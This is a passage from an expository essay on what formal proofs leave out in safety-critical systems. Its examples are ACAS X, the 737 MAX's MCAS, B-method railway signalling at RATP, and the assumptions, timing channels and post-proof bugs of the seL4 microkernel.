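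In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing and the intruder is descending from 1,200 feet above. Without an advisory, they would have crossed altitudes early enough to avoid a near-collision. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and a near-collision follows about 20 seconds later. The table is too large for anyone to have found this case by reading it. The developers traced much of the fault to how the table estimated horizontal timing and began improving that estimate.

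Many of the 15 billion are probably harmless. In the model, the pilot follows one advisory forever, but the real ACAS X can issue a new one every second and would often have corrected itself. The count also errs in the other direction, because the comparison left out the points between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates, and the adjustments it makes in flight for nearby ground or other equipped aircraft.

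The domain assumptions are strong. Sensors are perfect. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and one's own aircraft does not turn. The pilot obeys within five seconds, or three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight lines on the ground that most aircraft fly that way most of the time, which is true, but an intruder that turns or changes its rate of descent is hardly a remote possibility. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for restricting the intruder so severely. Their own proofs treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder has moves too. (For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers compressed the table into neural networks, which need proofs of another kind.)

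### The 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX also relied on assumptions about pilots, but these were false. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose back down. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Ejere. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, and on both flights MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

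MCAS was not formally verified, so the accidents are not evidence against formal proof, but they suggest that a proof would have helped little. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a function meant to trim the nose down when the sensed angle of attack passed a threshold, and to do so again five seconds after the pilot's last correction if the reading stayed high. MCAS did this, so a proof against such a specification would probably have succeeded.

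The problem began earlier, in the hazard assessment. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It based this classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force and, if the movement continued, follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

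Boeing tried to validate the rating with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a failed sensor. On the real aircraft, a failed sensor also set off the stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the accident crews had to handle the moving stabilizer and several warnings that the test pilots had not faced.

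The NTSB compared the assumptions with what the crews did on three flights: the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before the first accident, when the same aircraft had the same fault. The crews responded in three different ways, and they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", as the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The earlier Lion Air crew countered several MCAS activations before switching off the electric trim, and landed safely. The next crew fought more than 20 activations in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The recorder data suggest that they later switched it back on, and MCAS activated once more.

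The grade mattered because the lower-level requirements follow from it. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a grade of "catastrophic" would have ruled out a design that one bad sensor could trigger. The FAA's own review (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an aviation blog article, argues that "hazardous" would have been the right grade. Pulling the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer on earlier Boeing aircraft, but it did not stop MCAS, so the pilot also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds.

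JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents an international panel of regulators' review of the aircraft's certification. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, which the panel's chairman said turned a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the extension and left the hazard's grade unchanged. The panel found that the FAA's process for changed aircraft had been followed and handled separate changes well, but did not deal adequately with their combined effect or with human factors. According to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet's anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019), the panel also found that the documents sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The chairman wrote in a letter that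 compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

Both inquiries recommended changes to validation. The NTSB called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, including the effect of several alerts at once, and the panel asked the FAA to update its guidance on how quickly pilots recognize and react to failures. The technical board that reviewed the redesigned MCAS also went back to the hazard assessments at the start of the process. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that a meeting in September 2019 led to a new document explaining how Boeing's hazard assessments for the whole aircraft related to those for its individual systems.

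## How does railway signalling check its specifications?

Some railway engineers have proved large programs against their specific requirements since the 1990s, which Airbus could not do at reasonable cost. Most of them use the *B method*, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised and the Paris transport operator RATP promoted. Leuschel (2024) reports in *Programming in B* that around 100 metro lines run on a single Alstom product with code generated from B models. Because a B proof also assumes that its specification is correct, RATP and its contractors have developed separate checks on the specification, the track data and the assumptions about trains.

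### From an invariant to code

Signalling engineers divide a line into stretches of track called *blocks*. The informal requirement is that two trains are never in the same block at once. Software cannot move trains directly, so it reserves blocks for them, and each train may run only in the blocks reserved for it.

Work in B begins with an *abstract machine*, a module made up of variables and the operations that change them. This example needs one variable, res(t), the set of blocks that train t holds. The engineer then states an *invariant*, a property that must be true in every state the machine can reach:

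res(t) ∩ res(u) = ∅ for all trains t ≠ u

In words, no two trains hold the same block. Every set res(t) starts empty. The operation reserve(t, b) adds block b to res(t) if no train holds b, and otherwise changes nothing.

A tool reads the machine and generates its proof obligations. One is that the invariant is true at the start, which is obvious, since empty sets have nothing in common. Another is that the operation preserves it. Suppose the invariant holds and block b is free. After train t receives b, the overlap with any other train u is

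(res(t) ∪ {b}) ∩ res(u) = (res(t) ∩ res(u)) ∪ ({b} ∩ res(u)) = ∅

The first part is empty because the invariant held before, and the second is empty because u does not hold b. If the designer had forgotten to check that b was free, nobody could prove that the second part is empty. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, treat any obligation they cannot prove as a sign of a potential error.

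The next step is refinement. Common programming languages have no mathematical sets, so the engineer replaces them with an array, owner, which has one entry per block. The entry is the number of the train that holds the block, or 0 if the block is free. A formula links the two versions:

owner[b] = t if and only if b ∈ res(t), for every train t ≥ 1

The operation becomes "if owner[b] is 0, set it to t". A new proof obligation requires that if the array and the sets agree before the operation, they also agree after it. Refinement can also settle choices that the abstract machine left open. For example, if two trains ask for a block at the same moment, the abstract machine might require only that at most one get it, and a later version might give it to the nearer train.

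After enough refinements, the model contains only simple data and instructions, and a tool translates it into Ada or C. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for the signalling manufacturer GEC Alsthom, allowed no pointers, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory allocation.

Everything in this chain is about reservations, so engineers also need the domain assumption that each train stays inside the blocks it holds before they can conclude that two trains are never in one block. The invariant is also weak, because a program that never reserves anything satisfies it, like the sorting program that returns an empty list, even though no train could then leave the depot. Fully proved software can still fail if its specification is wrong. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) gives the example of a real metro autopilot that could not stop a train at a platform because of a specification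 error. Dehbonei and Mejia stopped testing individual procedures, because the proofs covered them, but kept functional tests, which compare the software with what the customer asked for.

### SACEM and Météor

RATP's first formal specification was for SACEM, and it was written after the code. SACEM was a train-protection system meant to cut the interval between trains on line A of the Paris regional railway from two and a half minutes to two. It was the first French signalling system to depend heavily on software for safety. Its validators had annotated the code with assertions, which state what should be true before and after each part runs, and proved that the code satisfied them. Dehbonei and Mejia report that the certification authorities then asked for validation as well as verification, meaning a check of the assertions themselves. Engineers wrote a formal specification of the critical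 modules, derived new assertions from it, and found these "more adequate and more complete" than the old ones.

Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, report that this work uncovered more than ten unsafe scenarios before the system entered service in 1989. (They call the notation Z, while Dehbonei and Mejia call it B; Abrial began both.) Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, adds that tests on the line first revealed unsafe behaviour after ordinary validation had finished.

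RATP concluded that its next system should start from the specification. It paid for a B toolset, Atelier B, and required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the safety software of Météor, the driverless line 14 that opened in October 1998. The software had over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada, according to Lecomte (2008), *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors Control/Command Systems*. Lecomte writes that nobody detected a bug after the proofs, during functional validation, integration, on-site tests or service, and that the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

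Lecomte works for ClearSy, which develops Atelier B. Bonvoisin, who headed a division of RATP's engineering department, makes the narrower claim that the software never needed modification once in service. RATP ran the line and would have known about any changes, but it had also chosen the method and paid for the tool.

Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) give the best evidence on the stronger claim in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, which describes the work of RATP's validation team. They confirm that Matra proved all 27,800 proof obligations. They also report that the team found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, over three versions of three applications, and that Matra corrected all the safety-critical ones before the latest release. They do not divide the anomalies between proved code, hand-written code and early versions, so the number does not refute Lecomte.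 But it makes "no bugs after proof" hard to accept as a description of the whole safety software, and no party without a stake in the project has confirmed that claim. The record in service is more believable, since both companies report it and a change to a metro's safety software is difficult to hide from its operator.

### Checking the documents, the hardware and the track

Boulanger and Gallardo's team also made 400 safety criticisms of Météor's specifications. Counts of criticisms and anomalies are not directly comparable, but the number suggests how much a proof of the code alone would have left unchecked.

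The team could find these problems because it started from the functional specification and the software requirements, both written in ordinary language, rather than from the B model. RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, independently of the supplier and by other methods. Its engineers criticized each function and listed the properties it should have. These properties described both what should happen and what must never happen, such as a train receiving a stopping point beyond the train in front.

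They then modelled each function in ASA+, a notation based on states and transitions that has little in common with B, and checked the properties on the model. From the models and their own experience, they wrote more than 5,000 functional tests and ran them on the real equipment, connected to a simulated railway. The models also supplied the expected result of each test. The tests could therefore expose a misreading of the documents in the B model. But both teams worked from the same documents, so only the critical reading could catch errors in the documents themselves.

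Many of the properties compared the computer's representation of the line with the physical line. Météor's sensors detect trains on fairly long sections of track, which the software divides into "virtual blocks". It uses the sensors, the trains' position reports and the result of the previous cycle to calculate which blocks are occupied. A proof that no two trains occupy the same virtual block is of little use if this calculation puts a train in the wrong place. Boulanger's *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software* lists agreement between the computed and actual positions of trains as a separate safety property.

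Fetzer thought no proof could rule out hardware faults. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) describes how SACEM's designers handled these separately, using a *coded processor* for hardware errors and formal methods for software faults.

A coded processor stores numbers with built-in redundancy. Suppose it stores every number multiplied by 97, so that 5 becomes 485 and 8 becomes 776. Their sum is 1,261, which is 97 × 13, so it is also correctly coded. A fault that flips one bit changes a stored number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97. The altered number is then no longer divisible by 97, so the equipment can detect the fault and go to a safe state. This test would not detect the computer reading 776 instead of 485, because both are multiples of 97, so real coded processors add a signature for each variable and a time stamp. The code shows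 only that the machine carried out the program as written.

The description of the track was another possible source of error. Matra kept Météor's software generic and put the layout of the line, the lengths of trains and similar facts into separate data. The B proofs relied on statements about these data, so a data error could make a premise false even if the code was unchanged. To check the data, RATP's engineers reconstructed the description of the line from what was loaded into each computer and compared it with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo write that this check alone identified "a great many errors".

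Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, describe how formal checking of railway data became routine. Engineers write each rule about the data in B's mathematical language (for example, that every signal in an interlocking's territory must be linked to that interlocking), and a tool lists every item that breaks it. People used to check about 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand, which usually took more than six months. The tool takes minutes, not counting the time to write the rules. Because a rule can be wrong, independent engineers read and test each one. Data can pass every rule and still place a signal ten metres from its real position, so somebody also has to compare the records with the railway.

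### What the standards ask for, and PERF

RATP could impose B on Matra, but not on the suppliers of later lines. Only two suppliers used the method in the early 2000s, and European procurement law barred public bodies from favouring them. The software standard did not help RATP require B either. EN 50128, which appeared in 2001, graded software by safety integrity level (SIL), rail's version of the assurance level. Bonvoisin explains that it "highly recommended" formal methods for safety-critical software at SIL 3 and 4, but still allowed suppliers to rely entirely on testing.

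EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and combined it with a separate standard for software on board trains. It keeps the SIL grades and still recommends formal methods without requiring them. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standards that the industry aligns its formal models with.

Because RATP could not choose how suppliers wrote their software, it learned to prove properties of finished software. Since 2010 it has used a method called PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"). A tool translates the supplier's program into a simple formal language. RATP's engineers write the safety properties and, separately, their assumptions about the environment. A proof engine then checks that each property is true at the start and that no step of the program leads from a state where it is true to one where it is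 false. If the engine cannot show this, it produces a counterexample, which may reveal a real danger or only mean that the engineers must first prove an intermediate property.

Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, gives an example from an *interlocking*, the system that stops signals and switches from being set in dangerous combinations. A switch that moves under a train can derail it, so a first version of the property is:

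approach_zone_occupied → ¬command_left ∧ ¬command_right

But a train waiting at a red signal also occupies the approach zone, and the interlocking must be able to set the switch for it. In the corrected version, a train counts as approaching only if the signal is green or a delay timer is running. This is closer to what people mean, but Dmitrieva notes that such high-level properties need a rather complex model of the environment. That model must also be correct, and Blanc and Ordioni warn proof engineers to "be careful of implicit hypothesis".

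Another of Dmitrieva's examples is the assumed direction of travel when the computer on a line 13 train starts. The requirement said that cab A leads, but the code had cab B. The assessors found the mismatch while writing the formal property, before they ran the proof engine. They used the code's value in the property and recorded the conflict in a comment beside it. The formal specification then matched the program rather than the requirement, which was the danger De Millo and colleagues had warned of, and resolving the conflict depended on somebody following up the comment.

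Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP has used PERF, it has found unsafe bugs that earlier validation missed, and that all of them were corrected before the software entered service. He also estimates that replacing tests with proof reduced validation work by roughly 25%. RATP is again judging its own method, though finding faults in other companies' software is harder to interpret in one's own favour than finding none in one's own. *B-PERFect* extends the approach to software that suppliers developed in B, so that even proved code gets a second, independent proof.

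### Writing down why the whole system is safe

Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software "almost" mastered by 2016, but the complete system far from mastered. A train-control system includes brakes, drivers, track and wiring as well as programs, and often no single document explains why they are safe together. ClearSy tried to produce such an explanation for New York's Flushing line, where Thales was installing automatic train control. ClearSy's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* dates the work to 2011–2013.

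Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *System level formal verification*, set out what they had to prove. At every moment, each train must have a *protection zone* that meets these conditions:

- The train is inside its zone, and its own brakes would keep it there.
- The zone contains only locked switches and no obstacle apart from the train.
- No two zones overlap.

The last condition resembles the invariant about reserved blocks. The first adds the missing assumption that trains stay where they should. ClearSy now had to derive this from facts about braking, slopes (which can double the stopping distance), wheel sensors and radio messages. Every fact that the proof used but did not establish went into a "book of assumptions" in plain English. The book names the kind of expert who can confirm each assumption and explains how to test it.

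In a simplified example, a signaller cancels a route, so its signal turns red. A train may already be too close to stop before the signal, so the interlocking waits for a fixed delay before it unlocks the switches beyond the signal. If the train has not yet reached the point where its driver can see the signal, the driver will see red in time to stop before it. If the driver could already see the signal when it changed, the train stops before the delay ends. If it stops short of the signal, it is not on the route. If it stops past the signal, the track equipment detects it and keeps the route locked.

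The argument is valid, but it assumes that the driver can see the signal until the train reaches it, and that detection begins exactly there. In reality, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and the equipment detects the train only slightly after. A train that stops in between can therefore wait undetected until the delay ends. The switches then unlock, and the driver, who cannot see the red light, may drive on to them. This can happen even if neither of the teams responsible for the two devices made a mistake. The fault becomes clear once somebody writes down both assumptions and asks a railway engineer whether visibility ends exactly where detection begins.

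About half of ClearSy's effort went into working out the reasoning in ordinary language with Thales and the operator. Writing and proving the B models took a third, and proofreading and documentation took the rest. Sabatier and Burdy say that formal tools served to make statements complete and catch errors, not to find the argument. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues say that ClearSy kept the models separate and only one or two pages long so that non-experts in B could read them. A single model of the whole signalling system would have been too long for these readers and still not detailed enough.

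The Flushing proof assumed that the interlocking behaved correctly. It did not cover the interlocking's wiring or the program code, including the software's map of the track. RATP wants to combine this kind of proof with PERF, so that the system proof produces the requirements that the code proof checks. In 2019, Blanc and Ordioni described this project as still in progress.

Some assumptions can be tested only in use. ClearSy calculated the safety of a platform-door controller for line 13 in Paris from estimates of how often disturbances would affect the sensors that detect trains. RATP then tried the doors at three platforms for eight months, with about 96,000 trains. Lecomte (2008) reports that there were no faults and that the trial confirmed the assumptions and made them more precise. The trial was too small to demonstrate the required safety directly, because 96,000 trains without a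 failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 32,000, and the target was a probability of less than 1 in 10 million. But disturbances to a sensor are much more common than dangerous failures, so eight months was long enough to measure them.

### The Cambrian line

An incident in Wales shows what can happen when nobody states such an assumption as a requirement. On the Cambrian Coast line, a computer sends speed limits to a display in the driver's cab. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary limits, which had failed to load when the signalling computer restarted the evening before. Nobody was hurt, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the temporary limit was 30 km/h to give people at the crossing enough warning.

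The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's 2019 report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, found that the signallers' screen had shown the speed limits as loaded. The designers had counted on signallers to check that screen as an independent safeguard, but what it displayed did not depend on what the trains would receive. The investigators concluded that the safety requirements for this part of the software had not been defined in enough detail.

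Formal methods play no part in the report's findings, so the incident is not evidence that a proof failed. The missing requirement would have been short: for every speed restriction r,

shown_to_signaller(r) → sent_to_trains(r)

A model checker might have found the restart that violates the property "the signaller's screen shows what the trains receive", but only if somebody had first written that property down. A proof that trains never collide would not have needed it. An argument in the Flushing style that covered level crossings would have had to include it, and someone would then have had to confirm that it was true.

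## What does the proof of an operating system kernel leave out?

A proof in B ends at the Ada or C program, so users must still trust the compiler that translates it and the processor that runs it. Researchers in Sydney have carried a proof further, to the machine code of an operating-system *kernel*, the software that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. A single bug in the kernel can do damage anywhere in the system. Their kernel, seL4, is a *microkernel*, which leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. In the overview *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, reports that it runs in defence systems and in electric cars made by NIO.

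The developers list the proof's assumptions and publish the faults that people find in the kernel. Comparing the two shows how well such a list works.

### From a specification to machine code

seL4 controls access with *capabilities*. A capability is a token that a program cannot forge and that gives it a right over one object, such as the right to write to a particular page of memory. Suppose one program asks the kernel to send a message to another. The *abstract specification* describes the result: the message goes through if the sender holds a capability for the channel, and not otherwise. An *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds pointers and optimizations for speed.

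*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team produced these versions. The designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and a tool translated it into the executable specification. People wrote the abstract specification and the C code. The team then proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof but relies on people to construct it. According to Heiser, this took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C.

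The proof still left out the compiler, which Heiser calls "likely buggy". C is also ambiguous, so the compiler might give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof. The team built tools that compare the compiler's machine code with the meaning the proof gives to the C code, rather than verifying the compiler itself. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the comparison should fail.

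### Security theorems as a check on the specification

All these steps show only that the machine code does what the abstract specification permits. To check the specification itself, the team proved short security theorems about it. In simplified form, the *integrity* theorem is:

If component A takes a step and object x changes, then A had authority to change x.

Suppose the abstract specification mistakenly let a program write to memory it had only a capability to read. C code with the same mistake would pass the refinement proof, but the integrity proof would fail because the program could change that memory without the authority to do so.

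The *confidentiality* theorem compares two runs of the system. Let s and t be states that differ only in something component B may not learn, such as A's secret key, and write s ≈ t if B can see no difference between them. If s′ and t′ are the states after the next step of each run, the theorem is roughly:

s ≈ t → s′ ≈ t′

Applied again and again, this means that B never sees a difference, whatever the key is, and so cannot learn it.

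Klein and colleagues say that these properties describe what people want from a kernel more directly than the functional specification does, and took much less effort to prove. But a short theorem can depend on long definitions, in this case those of "authority" and "see". Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

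The theorems also depend on how people set up the system. If they give two components write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow it. An older list of known caveats from the seL4 project includes a less obvious case, in which a user deletes a program's address space (its private view of memory) and creates another under the same identifier for a program with different rights. Unless the user first revokes the old capabilities for individual pages, whoever holds them can still remove those pages from the new address space, which the list says may not be what the user intended. The developers also test verified code to check whether its interface behaves as they meant it to, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* calls "testing the specification".

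### Which processors have which proofs

Each proof applies to one configuration of the kernel on one type of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent results from its *seL4 News*, which in 2026 announced proofs of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm and of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. Its information on machine code comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

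| Configuration | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The kernel can run whole guest operating systems in hypervisor mode. The mixed-criticality version limits how much processor time each program may use, which matters when a braking controller shares a computer with less important software. All the proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core, and Heiser says the verification of a multicore version is still in progress. A buyer of a product "based on seL4" therefore needs to know which configuration it uses.

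### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Two concern code that belongs to the kernel but lies outside the proof. About 340 lines of assembly language on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors, handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware. About 1,200 more lines start the kernel. The proof begins after this boot code has loaded the kernel into memory and brought it into a consistent state. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification, but that work is not part of the current proof.

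The third assumption is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. In formal models, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. But in an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory cells very rapidly, which can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there.

The fourth item is the management of caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Caches are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, and the TLB holds recently used translations of memory addresses. The proof leaves out both, assuming that operations on them do not affect the kernel's behaviour. According to the list, this is true "if they are used correctly".

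The proof covers virtual memory only in part. The developers verified how the kernel uses it to keep programs out of each other's memory. But the kernel's own reads and writes also go through address translation, which the kernel can change. The developers worked out which conditions would keep these accesses behaving normally and proved that the kernel satisfies them. Isabelle/HOL cannot check that they thought of every condition, so users have to trust that they did.

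The sixth assumption concerns direct memory access (DMA), in which a device writes to memory without going through the processor. A network card with a wrong address could overwrite the kernel. The proof therefore assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, and people must verify the drivers that control them. Some computers have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. Systems built on seL4 can use this unit, but no verified configuration accounts for it, so the proof doesn't cover the protection it gives.

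The seventh assumption, which matters only for confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 Foundation writes of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

The proof also depends on two more basic assumptions, that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked the proof correctly. The foundation thinks the seven assumptions above are much more likely to cause trouble, which seems right, since several of them already have.

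### Timing channels

Suppose seL4 isolates component A, which holds a secret key, from component B, which is programmed to discover it. The two components take turns on one processor and share its cache. B can read a value in 4 processor cycles if the value is in the cache and in 200 if it comes from main memory.

B first fills the cache with its own data. Then A runs and reads one memory location if the next bit of the key is 1 and a different one if it is 0. Suppose only the first location shares a place in the cache with some of B's data. When B runs again, it reads that data and counts the cycles. The bit was 1 if the read takes 200 cycles, because A pushed the data out of the cache, and 0 if it takes 4. With a thousand turns a second and no interference from anything else, B could read a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

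This does not contradict the confidentiality theorem, in which s ≈ t means that B's memory and registers are the same in both states, as far as the model describes them. The model does not include the contents of the cache or the time a read takes, so it cannot represent the difference between the two runs that a real B can detect with a clock. Heiser explains that official instruction-set descriptions leave out timing on purpose so that manufacturers can build faster chips that run the same programs. In terms of D, S ⊨ R, the entailment is valid, but an assumption in D is false.

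A proof based on an incomplete model of the processor can miss leaks that don't involve timing. In November 2012 Murray and other researchers finished the first confidentiality proof for seL4, after 3.5 person-years of work. They warned in their paper that if a processor had extra registers that the kernel never read, the kernel might fail to clear them when it switched between components, and the proof could still succeed. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a case on the processor they had used for the proof. Arm processors record whether a program has begun an exclusive access to memory, and the kernel did not clear this record on a switch. One component could conceivably have set the record and another tested it, sending a message one bit at a time. The team then used proof to search a much more detailed model of the Arm instruction set for other state that the kernel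 failed to clear.

Adding the cache to the model would not have been enough either, as Spectre showed in January 2018. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a piece of code that reads entry i of an array only if i is less than the array's length. A reasonable model of the cache could be used to prove that this code can affect only the parts of the cache that hold i, the array and the result. But a modern processor predicts the outcome of the comparison and starts reading before the comparison is finished. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache. An attacker who supplies an i far beyond the end of the array can therefore make the processor fetch data it should not touch, and later code can leave traces in the cache that depend on this data. A more detailed model could include such predictions, but Murray and van Oorschot point out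 that it might have to include some other exotic feature a year later.

Meltdown, which became public at the same time, let ordinary programs on many processors read the kernel's own memory. The processor fetched the forbidden data before enforcing the rule against reading it, and again left traces in the cache. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences against both attacks on x86 processors. The Meltdown defence keeps most of the kernel out of a program's address space while the program runs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* marks both defences as unverified in that version. seL4 had no confidentiality theorem for x86 that Meltdown could have undermined, and it still has none.

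Operating systems already protect memory, but Sison (2026) notes in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that merely accessing memory also changes the processor's internal state. *Time protection* is meant to stop one component from affecting another's timing through that state. In the example above, the kernel could empty the cache at every switch, so that B's first read always took 200 cycles. It could also reserve part of the cache for each component, so that A could never push out B's data. Emptying a cache takes longer if A has changed a lot of data, and B could measure the difference, so the kernel must also make every switch take the same time.

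To prove that this works, researchers need a model that includes caches and other hidden state, and a hardware guarantee that a reset clears that state. In June 2026, Sison was still describing obstacles to this proof for seL4. The finished proof will still rely on such guarantees, but they should be easier for a chip designer to test than the current assumption, which the developers know is false.

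### Where the faults have been

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It also says that in verified configurations people have found small defects in every class of code the proofs leave out. The developers are reporting on their own work, but the code is public and they write frank release notes.

The unverified configurations come from the same project as the verified ones, but they have had ordinary bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null pointer dereference that could crash a multicore version, and its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed faulty bookkeeping that could crash an x86 version. The functional correctness proof rules out errors like these, so careful programming alone does not explain the verified code's clean record.

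Better evidence comes from outsiders' tests of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert. Yang and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to look for cases where a compiler silently produces code that computes the wrong result. In a passage that the seL4 Foundation quotes, they report finding no such errors in the version of CompCert then under development, after about six years of processor time. Random testing can miss rare errors, but the same test found them in all the other compilers, which were unverified. Those compilers also all had bugs in the middle end, the part that improves the program before the final translation, and CompCert had none there.

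Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the verification rules out "kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) described a bug in every earlier version that let a program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, including in the configuration with the most complete set of proofs. A program could keep a capability for a page of memory that was no longer mapped and ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, so the operation caused a fault that stopped the whole system. The foundation rated the bug critical, although the two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 do not give components the capabilities needed to trigger it.

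The refinement proof remained valid because, in its model, a cache operation has no effect on the kernel's behaviour. The foundation therefore attributes the crash to a verification assumption. That describes the proof fairly, but whether the proof covered the missing check makes little difference to a user whose system has stopped. The phrase "if they are used correctly" left unstated a condition that the kernel itself failed to meet.

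The same release fixed a bug in how the kernel handled a register when switching between threads in hypervisor mode, which let one thread overwrite a value that another was about to read. The bug also affected verified configurations, because the proof assumes that the switching code is correct. According to the release notes, work on the new proofs for the mixed-criticality version uncovered some of the other issues.

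### Side effects of a proof

Murray and van Oorschot also note that a proof can change the system it is about. Engineers sometimes alter the code to make it provable, or restrict how people may use it. For example, the confidentiality theorem for seL4 requires switching off the kernel's delivery of interrupts, because seL4 does not isolate one component's interrupts from another's. An interrupt is a signal that a device sends when it needs servicing. Without interrupts, a driver has to keep checking its device for events.

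This restriction makes sense for a system that must keep hostile programs apart. But suppose that all the components come from trusted developers who only want to prevent accidental leaks through memory. They would like to leave interrupts on and still rely on the rest of the theorem, but they can't, because the theorem guarantees its conclusion only if all its assumptions are true. A weaker theorem about memory alone may well be provable, but Murray and van Oorschot knew of nobody who had proved it. They call proof a brittle form of assurance because once one assumption is false, it is hard to tell how much of the guarantee remains.

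Murray and van Oorschot also ask how far the changes that make a proof possible overlap with the changes that stop real attacks. The two sets may be nearly the same, or users may have to accept restrictions that stop no attack while the attacks that matter are outside the model. A change can even do harm. The seL4 team introduced a special scheduler so that they could prove the absence of leaks through stored data, and noted that it might open new timing channels. Two other researchers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections, so that they could prove it secure with standard techniques. Their proof does not settle whether the original was insecure or merely hard to analyse. Murray and van Oorschot offer these as possibilities to investigate, and have no figures for how often a proof makes a system worse.

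The seL4 developers argue that a short, explicit list of assumptions is far easier to check than thousands of lines of code. Gerwin Klein, who led the original verification, wrote in 2009 that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so anyone looking for an attack has to search what remains. The faults in the 16.0.0 release support his argument, since those in verified configurations were in places the list names.

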